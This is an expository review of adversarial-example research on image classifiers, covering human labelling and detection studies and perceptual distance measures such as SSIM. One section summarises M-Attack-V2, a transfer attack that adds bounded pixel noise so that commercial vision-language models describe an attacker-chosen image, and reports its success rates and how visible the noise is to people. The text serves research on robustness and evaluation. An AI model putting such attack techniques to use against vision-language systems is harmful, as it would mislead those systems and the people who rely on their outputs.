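For a CIFAR-10 image with $d = 3072$ values, an L2 distance of 6 gives an average change of about 28/255, and the L∞ limit of 0.1 allows changes of up to about 25/255. Both are more than three times the usual budget of 8/255. The researchers chose the L2 distance of 6 because they found no published upper bound for an imperceptible L2 change, and they took the L∞ limit from Goodfellow and colleagues. For L0, they changed a number of pixels typical of earlier attacks.

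### Labels at the usual CIFAR-10 budget

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues attacked their best adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled these attacked images, marking each answer as high or low confidence, and then labelled the unaltered versions. GPT-4 served as a fourth rater for the attacked images.

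The three people gave the original label to about 64% of the attacked images on average, roughly 25% less often than for the unaltered versions. GPT-4 gave it to 44%. The researchers used a fairly lenient test to decide whether an image had kept its class. They counted it as still valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. They counted the other 727 images as invalid.

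For 39% of the invalid images, most people gave the same wrong label as the network. A horse, for example, had come to look like a dog. In these images, which number about 280, or just under 3% of the test set, an ordinary benchmark attack seems to have replaced one class with another. The rest of the invalid images showed no clear object.

These counts are rough because they come from only three raters, all from one laboratory, who knew the dataset well. The raters also mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions, so the attack did not cause all of their errors. The 2,629 images were the ones the network had failed on, so they are probably harder than average. The study still narrows the gap left by the high thresholds of Sharif and colleagues, since it found that a noticeable minority of images do not keep their label at 8/255.

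### The highest robustness score worth aiming at

Because the usual robustness score counts only the original label as correct, a network that always agreed with people would score less than 100%. To estimate that score, Bartoldson and colleagues assume that people would correctly label all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right. Combining these with the raters' labels for the other 2,629 images gives an average human accuracy of 90.46%. Counting every valid image as correct instead gives a ceiling of 9,273 out of 10,000, or 92.7%.

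The same paper reached a similar figure by fitting formulas to the results of many training runs. The formulas predict how robust accuracy grows with the size of the network and the amount and quality of training data. With unlimited data of perfect quality, the predicted accuracy levels off near 90%. The researchers treat the match with the human estimate as support for both figures. The match may partly be a coincidence, because the prediction extrapolates far beyond the networks they trained, and the human estimate depends on three raters and an assumption.

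Neither figure is a fixed limit, because AutoAttack makes new images for each network it tests, and the share that people would label differently may be higher or lower for another network. But a CIFAR-10 score in the high nineties at 8/255 is reason to suspect that a network is giving the original label to images that people would no longer label that way. Their best network scored 73.71%, far below that range, so invalid images explain only part of its shortfall.

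Bartoldson and colleagues propose leaving the invalid images out of the benchmark, which raises their network's score to 79.49% and the estimated human score to 96.46%. Leaving them out would make scores easier to interpret, but the raters never looked at the 7,371 attacked images on which the network kept the original label, so any of those that had changed class still count as successes.

A preliminary check suggests that invalid images also get into training. In one example, the weaker ten-step attack used during training changed an image of a horse into one that could be either a horse or a dog, but the training label was still "horse". Bartoldson and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

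### Redirecting what people see in larger photographs

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, show that relabelling also occurs with images larger than thumbnails. In their main analysis, they altered 224-by-224 photographs within L2 budgets of up to 30. The full budget corresponds to an average change of about 20 steps out of 255, less than in the L2 study by Sharif and colleagues. Random changes of that size do not normally stop people from recognising an object.

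The changes were computed using four versions of ResNet-50, one ordinary and three adversarially trained with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. In one experiment the attack pushed each picture away from its own class, and in another towards a chosen class. The 119 participants, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and then chose from nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab.

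Changes computed with the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. But changes with a budget of 30, computed with the network trained at a budget of 3, made about 90% of people's answers differ from the original class. In the targeted experiment, people chose the intended class about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Blending in a real picture of the intended class within the same budget hardly influenced their answers, so the network's changes were a much more efficient way to alter what people saw.

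People saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds, but no mask followed it, and Gaziv and colleagues report that varying the viewing time from 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference to how often people chose a class other than the original. The targeted method also worked on pictures from the internet and social media, for which people chose the intended class 55% of the time.

The paper's term "low-norm" needs some care, though. An L2 distance of 19 was enough for Tramèr and colleagues' pineapple, so a limit of 30 unsurprisingly leaves room for a new object. An L2 limit also lets an attack concentrate its changes. If the attack uses the whole limit on a tenth of the pixel values, those values change by about 62 steps on average, enough to draw something quite visible. The new finding is that a network can choose these changes automatically for most photographs and a wide range of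 target classes.

An L2 budget of 30 is also ten times the budget of 3 common in adversarial training on photographs of this size. In the targeted experiment, the intended class first exceeded 10% of people's answers at a budget of about 9. Moving every value in such a photograph by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 12. People may therefore relabel some large photographs at an L∞ limit of 8/255 too, but we can't conclude this from the L2 distance alone, because an attack with an L∞ limit spreads its changes differently. Gaziv and colleagues also tried L∞ limits and found the effects comparable, but judged this only by looking at the pictures.

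### Effects on hurried viewers

Other experiments used ordinary networks and looked for much weaker effects. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) wanted changes that would mislead a hurried viewer but not one with plenty of time. They allowed changes of up to 32 out of 255 in pixel value, which people could see, and judged that the pictures generally kept their class.

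To make the changes more likely to affect people, the researchers designed them to fool ten networks at once, and added a layer to each network that blurs an image roughly as the eye does. The 38 participants saw a picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten flashing patterns that cut short further visual processing. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. For comparison, they also saw pictures with the same change added upside down, which keeps its size and texture but breaks its match with the picture.

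Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues later reanalysed these data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). People's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval) with the properly aligned changes than with the flipped ones. The effect was moderate, with a Cohen's d (the difference divided by the typical spread of scores) of 0.66. Networks not used to make the pictures were fooled by the aligned changes 57% to 89% of the time, while the flipped changes altered their answers on fewer than 1.5% of images.

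A higher error rate could just mean that the aligned changes hid useful parts of the picture. Elsayed and colleagues therefore included trials in which neither answer was right. They might show an aeroplane altered towards "dog" by up to 40 steps and ask whether it was a cat or a dog. Participants picked the attack's target class more often than chance for all three pairs of classes, so the changes also carried some information about that class.

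Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test with 50 other people and no time limit. The effect on errors became smaller but did not disappear, with error rates of 13.5% for the aligned changes and 8.9% for the control images. The researchers acknowledge that hidden detail may explain part of the original effect.

### Choosing between two subtly altered pictures

Veerabadran and colleagues then tested smaller changes, of 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps out of 255, on 256-by-256 photographs. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they liked, and picked the one that looked more like a given class. For instance, they might have to say which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. Because the original object is no guide to the answer, even a faint influence from the alterations can show up in the choices.

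Three experiments, each with nearly 400 people, used different pairs of images. The first compared a picture altered to look more like its own class with a copy altered to look less like that class. The second compared a change towards a wrong class with a left-to-right mirror image of the same change. The third compared changes towards two different wrong classes. Averaged over all sizes of change, people chose the version the networks favoured more often than chance, by 3 to 5 percentage points in the first experiment and 5 to 7 in each of the others.

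In the experiment with two wrong classes, people's choices matched the attack on 52% of trials when the changes were at most 2 steps. The effect is statistically reliable but tiny (Cohen's d of 0.18). If the alteration determined some choices and people guessed the rest, it would have determined about 4 in every 100. The choices of a network not used in the attack matched it 85.3% of the time.

The experiment shows a small influence on perception, with no sign that the labels changed. When people classified single pictures directly, they made relatively few errors even with changes of 16 steps. The 52% figure does suggest that people could sometimes tell the two versions apart, since they would have no basis for preferring one of two indistinguishable images. But each version had its own change of up to 2 steps, so a pixel could differ by up to 4 steps between them. The experiment therefore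 does not test whether people can tell an original from a copy changed by 2 steps.

Forced choices can also exaggerate how much people agree with networks. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reported that people could anticipate the labels networks gave to many kinds of fooling image, including collages and patterns like television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found this agreement weak and highly variable. They attributed much of it to educated guesses, in which people matched a superficial feature such as colour to one of the few answers offered. When they controlled for the choice of images and answers, agreement fell almost to chance.

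That criticism applies less to the experiment with two wrong classes, because people answered different questions about the same pair. When the question changed from "which is more like a cat?" to "which is more like a truck?", their preferences shifted in the direction expected from the attack. A general liking for the sharper or less noisy picture would not produce that shift. Small texture cues, such as a faint suggestion of fur, still could, but those may well be what the attack adds.

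### Why the attacked network matters

Changes of up to 32 steps made people under time pressure slightly less accurate, while changes of up to 8 steps made some CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable to people with no time limit. Image size and viewing conditions partly explain why the smaller changes had the larger effect, but the kind of network under attack also matters.

| Experiment | Image width (pixels) | Change per value, out of 255 | Network attacked | Effect on people |
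|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharif and colleagues, L∞ | 32 | up to 25 | Adversarially trained | Accuracy 91% to 36% on misleading images |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 32 | up to 8 | Adversarially trained | 727 of 10,000 images invalid |
| Gaziv and colleagues | 224 | 20 on average | Adversarially trained | About 90% of answers changed |
| Gaziv and colleagues | 224 | 20 on average | Ordinary | Almost none |
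| Veerabadran and colleagues | 256 | up to 2 | Ordinary | 52% agreement in a forced choice |

The two rows from Gaziv and colleagues give the best comparison because they share the same starting photographs, task and budget. An ordinary network has many weaknesses that people don't share, so an attack can usually fool it with a pattern that means nothing to a person. Adversarial training removes many of those weaknesses, so an attack more often has to change features that people also use, such as the outline of a muzzle or the texture of feathers.

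Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer a geometric explanation that fits this pattern. They estimated how many dimensions are spanned by the images that a network confidently assigns to one class. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with 10 to 20 for real photographs of a class. A set with that many dimensions comes close to almost any picture, so a small change to a dog photograph can make the network label it "cat" without adding anything that looks like a cat. The sets for more robust networks had fewer dimensions, but even the best networks' sets still had far more than the real photographs.

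Salvatore and colleagues also write that the changes that fool networks do not fool people. This is nearly true of attacks on ordinary networks, but the invalid images of Bartoldson and colleagues show that it is too strong a claim for attacks on the most robust ones.

The few label-changing images inside the budget hardly affect an ordinary network's benchmark score, which depends on the images that attacks find. They matter more for a certificate, which also covers images that no attack would normally produce. The hand-edited digits and deliberately misleading photographs are therefore fair counterexamples to the certificate's assumption that labels stay the same, even if they are untypical.

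## Which changes people notice: detection experiments

People can notice changes that are much too small to alter the label they give a picture. To find out whether an altered picture is indistinguishable from the original, or at least unsuspicious on its own, researchers have to ask people about the change itself, and the answers depend heavily on how they ask.

### The smallest change that people report

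Sen and colleagues tested the claim that, for some $p$, a typical observer starts to notice changes to a given image at a single Lp distance. They recruited 68 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and showed them photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, each 299 by 299 pixels. The right arrow key strengthened a change to the photograph by one step, and the left arrow key undid a step. Participants submitted the picture as soon as it looked different from the original. They knew that pixel values would change, but not which ones or how far the change had progressed.

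Each person did this for ten kinds of change to each photograph. In four further trials, included to check attention, the picture stayed the same until strength 20, when it turned very noisy. The researchers excluded anyone who submitted a strength below 18 or above 22 in any of these trials. Only 42 people remained, so the results describe careful observers.

Two of the ten kinds of change came from standard attacks on the classifier Inception V3, namely the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent. Sen and colleagues designed the other eight to make Lp distances easy to compare. They chose a set of $s$ pixel values and moved every value in the set by the same number of steps $a$ out of 255, upwards if it was below 128 and downwards otherwise. The distance from the original is then

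$$\|x - x_0\|_p = \left(\sum_{i=1}^{s} a^p\right)^{1/p} = a\,s^{1/p}$$

Suppose two such changes each affect $s$ values, and a person first notices one at strength $a_1$ and the other at strength $a_2$. If people noticed a change once its Lp distance reached a threshold $r$, then $a_1 s^{1/p}$ and $a_2 s^{1/p}$ would both equal $r$, so $a_1$ would equal $a_2$. This holds for every positive $p$ and every $r$, so the researchers did not need to know either. If people notice the two changes at different strengths, no Lp threshold can determine when they notice a change.

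All the changes in this table affect 288 values, yet people noticed them at quite different strengths.

| Photograph | Values changed | Median strength when noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | Red values of scattered pixels | 62 |
| Cat | Red values around the eyes | 37 |
| Panda | Red values of 288 scattered pixels | 57.5 |
| Panda | All three values of 96 scattered pixels | 31 |

If the thresholds were alike, differences this large would arise by chance in about one in 100,000 samples for the cat and one in 5,000 for the panda. Sen and colleagues had expected the cat result, because people presumably pay attention to eyes. But the values around the eyes are also close together, and the experiment does not separate the effect of attention from the effect of clustering, neither of which Lp distances take into account.

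The panda picture produced another result that no p-norm can explain. A change confined to a central square of 101 by 101 pixels became noticeable at a median strength of 6, while a change to every value in the picture took 9.5. If an Lp distance determined what people notice, changing more values would never require a greater strength to be noticed. The researchers suggest that the edge of the square stood out against the black and white animal. L0 also can't explain why people noticed a change only at a certain strength, because it stays the same as the change grows stronger.

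Three photographs are enough to refute a claim about all images, since that takes only one counterexample, but they are too few to show how large the mismatch usually is.

The results also give a rough idea of how visible the common budgets are. On the panda, the median participant noticed the fast gradient sign noise at an L1 distance of 1,068,581, or about 4 steps for each of the picture's 268,203 values. The field's standard panda picture, with a change of one step, is well below that threshold, but a budget of 8/255 allows changes twice as large as the threshold. On the macaw, people noticed the projected gradient descent noise at a root-mean-square change of only about 2 steps. They noticed lower contrast, produced by moving every value towards the middle of the range, at about 8.5 steps.

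A small enough L∞ budget can be sufficient for indistinguishability, but it is far from necessary. In this experiment, an L∞ cap of one step would probably have hidden every change from the typical participant, but it would also have excluded many changes that nobody saw. When Sen and colleagues changed a single red value in the whole picture by 128 steps, many participants gave up without noticing anything.

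### Which measure fitted least badly

Sen and colleagues then applied other distances to the pictures that participants had submitted. None of these distances gave about the same value for every just-noticeable version of a photograph, as a measure that matched perception would.

Earth mover's distance is the least total movement that turns one distribution into another. The researchers computed it between the pictures' histograms of pixel values. In the cat picture, a just-noticeable change to the whole picture was much farther from the original than a just-noticeable change to a small box. This version of the distance is easy to criticize, because a histogram records how many pixels have each value but not where they are. A photograph with its pixels shuffled is therefore at distance zero from the original.

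SSIM also gave significantly different values for two just-noticeable changes to the panda image, a change to every value and the fast gradient sign noise. To test a measure based on a neural network, the researchers compared activations in the last hidden layer of Inception V3. On the macaw, the median L2 distance between activations was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for the projected gradient descent noise. This comparison put the network at a disadvantage because the noise was designed to disrupt Inception V3 itself. The result is therefore little evidence about the features of other networks, or about distances fitted to human judgements.

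Of the measures, the L3 distance varied least. Two changes to the cat show why an intermediate $p$ might do best. People noticed a change to an 8 by 12 pixel box at a median strength of 35, and a change to a 101 by 101 pixel box at a median strength of 12.

| Distance at the median threshold | Small box | Large box | Large divided by small |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 10,080 | 367,236 | 36.4 |
| L2 | 594 | 2,099 | 3.5 |
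| L3 | 231 | 375 | 1.6 |
| L∞ | 35 | 12 | 0.3 |

L1 and L2 give too much weight to the number of changed values, and L∞ gives it none. A $p$ of about 4.4 would give the two boxes the same distance, but no choice of $p$ helps with the pairs in which both changes affect the same number of values.

To rank the measures, Sen and colleagues divided each distance $\rho$ by the distance from the photograph to an all-black image $\mathbf{0}$. They then took the standard deviation over all participants and all kinds of change, leaving out the trials in which people gave up:

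$$\mathrm{std}\left(\frac{\rho(x, x_0)}{\rho(x_0, \mathbf{0})}\right)$$

The result depends on how a measure is scaled. Suppose two just-noticeable pictures score 0.1 and 0.2 on some measure. Squaring the measure changes the scores to 0.01 and 0.04, which shrinks the gap from 0.1 to 0.03 but keeps all pictures in the same order. L3's advantage over SSIM and the network features is therefore uncertain. Its advantage over the other pixel norms is somewhat better supported, since the boxes on the cat show a similar pattern without the division.

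Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar (2019), in *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*, guide the attack with a person's judgment instead of a distance formula. An evolutionary search produces a batch of up to 20 altered images, the person picks those that look closest to a fixed original, and the search builds the next batch from them. About ten rounds were enough to find an image that the classifier mislabeled, even for networks trained to resist L∞ changes. They report that different people made similar choices, and that these choices could differ from the images with the smallest L1 distance.

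The method ranks images by similarity to the original, which is enough for this kind of search. But the closest image in a batch may still look plainly different from the original, so picking it doesn't show that people can't tell the two apart. The tests also used small images (MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and traffic signs).

### Rating pictures without the original

People who see an altered picture in ordinary life seldom have the original to compare it with. Fazlija and colleagues built the SCOOTER framework for that situation. Participants see one picture at a time and rate it from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). In the main study, each person rated 50 real ImageNet photographs and 50 altered ones, mixed with six attention checks.

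Before starting, participants had to pass a colour-vision test and read a guide to signs of editing, such as unnatural colours and unusually sharp edges. They then had to find the modified picture in at least five of six practice pairs. Of the 599 people invited, 346 met all the requirements. They had no time limit and spent an average of 6.8 seconds on each picture.

The study covered six attacks, each with its own group of 50 to 74 people. Three of the attacks alter colours. SemAdv shifts hue and saturation, cAdv recolours with a colourisation network, and NCF borrows colours from real photographs. The other three use diffusion models, which generate pictures by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. DiffAttack changes a photograph's compressed representation inside such a model until the classifier misclassifies the picture, and uses the model's attention maps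 to preserve the layout. AdvPP samples new pictures from a distribution that favours those that the classifier misclassifies and that are close in meaning to the original. ACA moves a photograph's compressed representation through the range of pictures that the model can generate, and often produces a new picture that only vaguely resembles the original.

SCOOTER counts an attack as imperceptible only if it passes an equivalence test, meaning the ratings must rule out an average gap of more than 0.2 points, in either direction, between real and altered pictures. An ordinary significance test would work poorly here because a study with very few ratings might find no significant difference even for a crude attack.

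| Attack | Fooled the network | Average rating, altered | Average rating, real | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

All six attacks failed. Fazlija and colleagues later tested a seventh, which alters pictures to fool a group of other networks, on the assumption that they will also fool the target. It failed too. Its altered pictures averaged −0.52, against 0.49 for real ones, and it fooled the target network on only 3.6% of the photographs.

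The margin of 0.2 is somewhat arbitrary. The researchers drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of the first three experiments, measured how much the average rating of real photographs varied, and set the margin to cover that variation. It therefore reflects sampling noise rather than how large a gap would matter in practice. But the smallest gap for any of the seven attacks was about 1.0, so a margin several times wider would have led to the same conclusion.

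The real photographs also received fairly low ratings, at best about one point out of two. In the first six experiments, they scored lowest in the groups that saw AdvPP and ACA pictures. Those groups also took longer, about 23 minutes on average compared with 18 to 19 for the other four. The more convincing fakes seem to have made people doubt real photographs, so the gap between the ratings of real and altered pictures is a better guide than the rating of the altered pictures alone.

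SemAdv, a colour attack and the oldest and simplest of the six, had a smaller gap than DiffAttack and came close to ACA, both of which are diffusion-based. Fazlija and colleagues had expected the diffusion-based attacks to look more natural than all the colour attacks. They describe SemAdv's changes as subtle and greyish, while DiffAttack often leaves unnaturally smooth textures or garbles written text.

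### Did the robust network force larger changes?

The attacks had to fool a ResNet-50 adversarially trained against L∞ changes of 4/255. Fazlija and colleagues chose this network so that tiny pixel changes would not be enough to fool it, and they used only photographs that it classified with high confidence. Both choices may have forced larger and uglier changes than an ordinary network would have required.

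Some evidence suggests that this happened. Fazlija and colleagues note that the colour patches of cAdv and the strong tints of NCF are more pronounced in their own pictures than in the samples from the original papers. They suggest that the earlier papers may have picked flattering samples, or that the robust network required larger changes. Bhattad and colleagues made their cAdv pictures to fool an ordinary network, and people who saw them for three seconds found them almost as realistic as unaltered ones. In SCOOTER, cAdv's pictures averaged −1.67. The robust network may explain part of this contrast but not all of it, because the task and the viewing time also differed.

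Fazlija and colleagues also counted how many of four ordinary networks each picture fooled. The count hardly correlated with people's ratings (between −0.16 and 0.08, depending on the attack), which they took as a sign that their findings are not specific to one network. But all the pictures came from the six attacks on the robust ResNet-50, so the test can't show how small the changes could have been against an undefended target. Finding that out would require new pictures and new ratings, and they estimate that the ratings would cost about $293 per attack.

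Testing on a robust network is still a reasonable way to learn whether unrestricted attacks threaten a defended system, but it is a less fair test of the original claims, which were mostly about ordinary networks.

The ratings also cover only the pictures that fooled the network, so comparing attacks partly means comparing different sets of photographs. AdvPP received the best ratings, but it succeeded on only 241 of 2,966 photographs, perhaps the ones that needed the least alteration. NCF received the worst ratings and succeeded on more than 2,700.

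### Automatic scores and human ratings

SCOOTER studies take time and money, so an automatic score that predicted people's ratings would be useful. Fazlija and colleagues tried 15 measures that compare an altered picture with its original, including SSIM and LPIPS. They computed each measure's rank correlation with people's ratings separately for each attack. The most consistent measure was TOPIQ, a neural network that scores image quality.

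| Attack | Correlation between TOPIQ and ratings | Average number of ratings per picture |
|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 0.46 | 8.8 |
| DiffAttack | 0.27 | 2.2 |
| ACA | 0.14 | 2.3 |
| NCF | 0.13 | 1.7 |
| AdvPP | 0.10 | 10.4 |
| cAdv | −0.06 | 3.4 |

Only SemAdv's correlation reached 0.3. One reason may be that many pictures received only two or three ratings (last column, calculated from the numbers of participants and pictures). Averages of so few ratings are noisy, which would limit the correlation of even a perfect measure. Noise is not the whole explanation, because AdvPP's pictures had the most ratings and still showed almost no correlation.

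The correlations may also be low because all 15 measures calculate how far a picture is from its original, whereas the participants judged whether a picture looked modified without seeing the original. If an attack neatly changes a car from red to blue, the picture is far from its original but can still look genuine. The low correlations are therefore good evidence that these measures do not predict whether people suspect a change, but weaker evidence about how well they predict visible differences between a picture and its original.

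Scores that compare whole collections of pictures did worse. NCF scored best of the six on the Fréchet distance, a common measure of how realistic generated images are, although people found its pictures the least convincing.

GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, gave ratings closer to people's when it received instructions similar to theirs. It rated 96% of the real photographs as real and about 89% to 95% of the pictures from SemAdv, cAdv, NCF and DiffAttack as modified. But it detected only 61% of the pictures from ACA and 29% of those from AdvPP, the attack that people also found hardest to detect.

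### Pixel noise aimed at vision-language models

SCOOTER left out attacks with a pixel budget, but people sometimes notice those too. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents M-Attack-V2, which alters a picture so that a vision-language model describes a different picture chosen by the attacker. Because the attacker cannot inspect the commercial models, the method optimises the noise against openly available image encoders and relies on it also working on the commercial models. An L∞ budget limits the noise.

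In one of two small user studies, people saw 25 altered and 25 clean pictures in random order and labelled each as "perturbed" or "clean". The table shows the results, averaged over ten groups of viewers, beside the attack's success against GPT-6 Astra at the same perturbation budgets.

| L∞ budget | Fooled GPT-6 Astra | Altered pictures identified | Clean pictures wrongly called altered |
|---|---|---|---|
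| 8/255 | 44% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| 16/255 | 68% | 42% | 2% |

Zhao and colleagues point out that 58% of the altered pictures passed as clean at the larger budget. A low detection rate can mean that people don't see a change, but it can also mean that they hesitate to call a picture altered. Psychologists separate the two by using the false alarms as well. If $H$ is the share of altered pictures that people call altered, and $F$ is the share of clean pictures that they call altered, then

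$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is again the inverse of the normal distribution function. A $d'$ of 0 means that people cannot tell the two kinds of picture apart. Here it comes to about 0.9 at a budget of 8 and 1.9 at a budget of 16. Under the usual assumptions, an observer with these scores who saw an altered and a clean picture together would pick out the altered one about 73% and 90% of the time. These conversions are rough, because they start from group averages, but they suggest that the noise was a good deal more visible than the detection rates alone imply.

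The other study compared four attacks, all with a budget of 16/255. Ten people each saw 40 pictures, ten from each attack, and selected the 20 that looked most perturbed. The researchers had told them that exactly half were perturbed, although all 40 were.

| Attack | Average change per value, out of 255 | Selected as perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 13.8 | 84% |
| SSA-CWA | 15.0 | 54% |
| M-Attack | 7.7 | 30% |
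| M-Attack-V2 | 9.7 | 32% |

The last column has to average 50% because everyone had to select half of the pictures, so the figures rank the attacks but don't show how often people would have spotted them unprompted. People selected AnyAttack's pictures almost three times as often as M-Attack's at the same L∞ budget. The two M-Attack versions use less of that budget on average, which explains part of the difference. But people also selected AnyAttack's pictures far more often than SSA-CWA's, even though AnyAttack's changes were slightly smaller on average, so the pattern of the noise must matter too. With ten participants, the difference between 30% and 32% isn't meaningful.

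### How the designs differ

Participants in Sen and colleagues' study noticed noise of about 4 steps on the panda, while most of the altered pictures in Zhao and colleagues' study passed as clean at 8 or even 16 steps. The studies used different pictures and noise patterns, and they also gave participants different tasks.

| Experiment | Original available | What viewers knew | Time per picture | Answer |
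|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just-noticeable difference | Yes, by going back | A change would appear | No limit | The strength at which they noticed |
| Realism of warped images (stAdv) | Yes, side by side | They had to choose the more realistic picture | 2 seconds | One picture of the pair |
| SCOOTER | No | Many pictures were modified, with examples of the signs | No limit | Rating from −2 to +2 |
| M-Attack-V2, sorting | No | Some pictures were perturbed | Not stated | "Perturbed" or "clean" |
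| M-Attack-V2, selecting | No | Half were perturbed (in fact all were) | Not stated | 20 pictures out of 40 |

Only the experiment by Sen and colleagues comes close to measuring whether people can tell the original and altered pictures apart. Participants could return to the original, which makes faint changes easier to find, so a change they missed is very likely to go unnoticed elsewhere. But someone who sees only the altered picture may not notice a difference that is visible in a direct comparison.

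A time limit makes a test easier for an attack to pass, because a viewer with more time might see a difference that people miss in two or three seconds. SCOOTER's participants had no time limit, and a leaderboard rewarded correct ratings.

SCOOTER and both M-Attack-V2 studies also warned their viewers, and at least half of the pictures in each were altered. A guard who watches thousands of ordinary faces doesn't expect altered ones and would probably miss more. The failure of all seven attacks in SCOOTER is therefore strong evidence that alert people can detect them, but we can't infer from it how often an unsuspecting person would. Sharif and colleagues did not warn their participants about altered images, but they recorded only which object people saw. Testing suspicion without a warning takes many participants, because asking someone whether a picture looks modified puts them on guard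 for every later picture, so each person can give only one unwarned answer.

None of these detection experiments asked people what the pictures showed. This matters most for ACA, whose output can be practically a new picture. More than half of its rated pictures also fooled all four ordinary networks that Fazlija and colleagues tried. The attack may carry over well from one network to another, or many of the pictures may no longer show the original object, in which case the networks' answers should have changed.

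## Structural similarity, colour difference and transport distance as bounds

In the detection experiments, people noticed some changes far more readily than others at the same Lp distance, depending on the location and pattern of the changed pixels. Engineers had long used formulas that account for some of this, for instance to judge compressed pictures or match printed colours. Researchers have tried several as replacements for the Lp norm, mainly structural similarity, the CIEDE2000 colour difference and Wasserstein distance. Each corrects a particular fault of Lp distance, but none matches human judgement in general.

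### How SSIM scores a patch

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares two images through small windows. For windows $x$ and $x'$ with mean values $m$ and $m'$, standard deviations $s$ and $s'$, and covariance $q$, it multiplies three terms:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,x') = \underbrace{\frac{2mm' + C_1}{m^2+{m'}^2+C_1}}_{\text{luminance}} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{2ss' + C_2}{s^2+{s'}^2+C_2}}_{\text{contrast}} \cdot \underbrace{\frac{q + C_3}{ss'+C_3}}_{\text{structure}}$$

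The luminance term compares average brightness, and the contrast term compares how much the pixel values vary. The structure term measures whether the values rise and fall in the same places. Identical windows score 1, and comparing a window with its negative gives a score below 0. The constants prevent division by zero. For pixel values from 0 to 1, they are usually $C_1 = 0.0001$, $C_2 = 0.0009$ and $C_3 = C_2/2$. A typical window is 11 by 11 pixels, with more weight on the pixels near its centre. The score for the whole image is the average over all window positions.

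A patch of four pixels with the values 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6 has faint stripes. Its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is 0.1.

| Patch after the change | Change to each value | Luminance | Contrast | Structure | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.7, 0.5, 0.7 (brighter) | 0.1 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 (no stripes) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 0.6, 0.8, 0.6, 0.8 (brighter still) | 0.2 | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
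| 0.6, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 (shifted by one pixel) | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | −0.91 | −0.91 |

Every Lp distance is the same for brightening the patch by 0.1 as for erasing its stripes. SSIM improves on this by scoring the two changes 0.98 and 0.08. But it scores a one-pixel shift, which people barely notice, worse than erasing the stripes (last row).

Both results follow from a piece of algebra that Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, take from earlier mathematical work on SSIM. The contrast and structure terms multiply to

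$$\frac{2q+C_2}{s^2+{s'}^2+C_2} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x-x')}{s^2+{s'}^2+C_2}$$

The variance on the right is the squared L2 distance per pixel, after subtracting any uniform change in brightness. Within each window, SSIM is therefore a kind of L2 distance that gives little weight to uniform brightening and measures the remaining difference relative to the contrast already there. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, about 8 steps out of 255, lowers the score of a flat grey patch to 0.5. The same noise on a patch with strong texture (a standard deviation of 0.2) leaves the score at about 0.99. An attacker with an SSIM budget will therefore change textured regions such as grass and fur, where people also find changes harder to see, rather than smooth regions such as sky.

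### Aligning the images first

Rozsa, Rudd and Boult (2016), in *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation*, dealt with the problem of shifts by lining up the two images before comparing them. Their example was a face verification system. A human operator accepts slightly different views of a face as the same person, so they wanted a measure that does too. Their perceptual adversarial similarity score (PASS) is

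$$\mathrm{PASS}(x', x) = \mathrm{SSIM}\big(\psi(x', x),\, x\big)$$

where ψ moves the altered image $x'$ into the best possible alignment with $x$. The permitted movements are homographies, which include shifts, rotations, changes of size and changes of perspective. A search picks the one that makes the two images correlate most strongly, ignoring differences in overall brightness and contrast.

Rozsa and colleagues count a misclassified image as adversarial only if its PASS is at least τ, a threshold that may differ between networks and datasets. In one example, the fast gradient sign method made GoogLeNet classify an image of a goldfish as a starfish, but they recorded the attack as a failure because the image's PASS was below τ.

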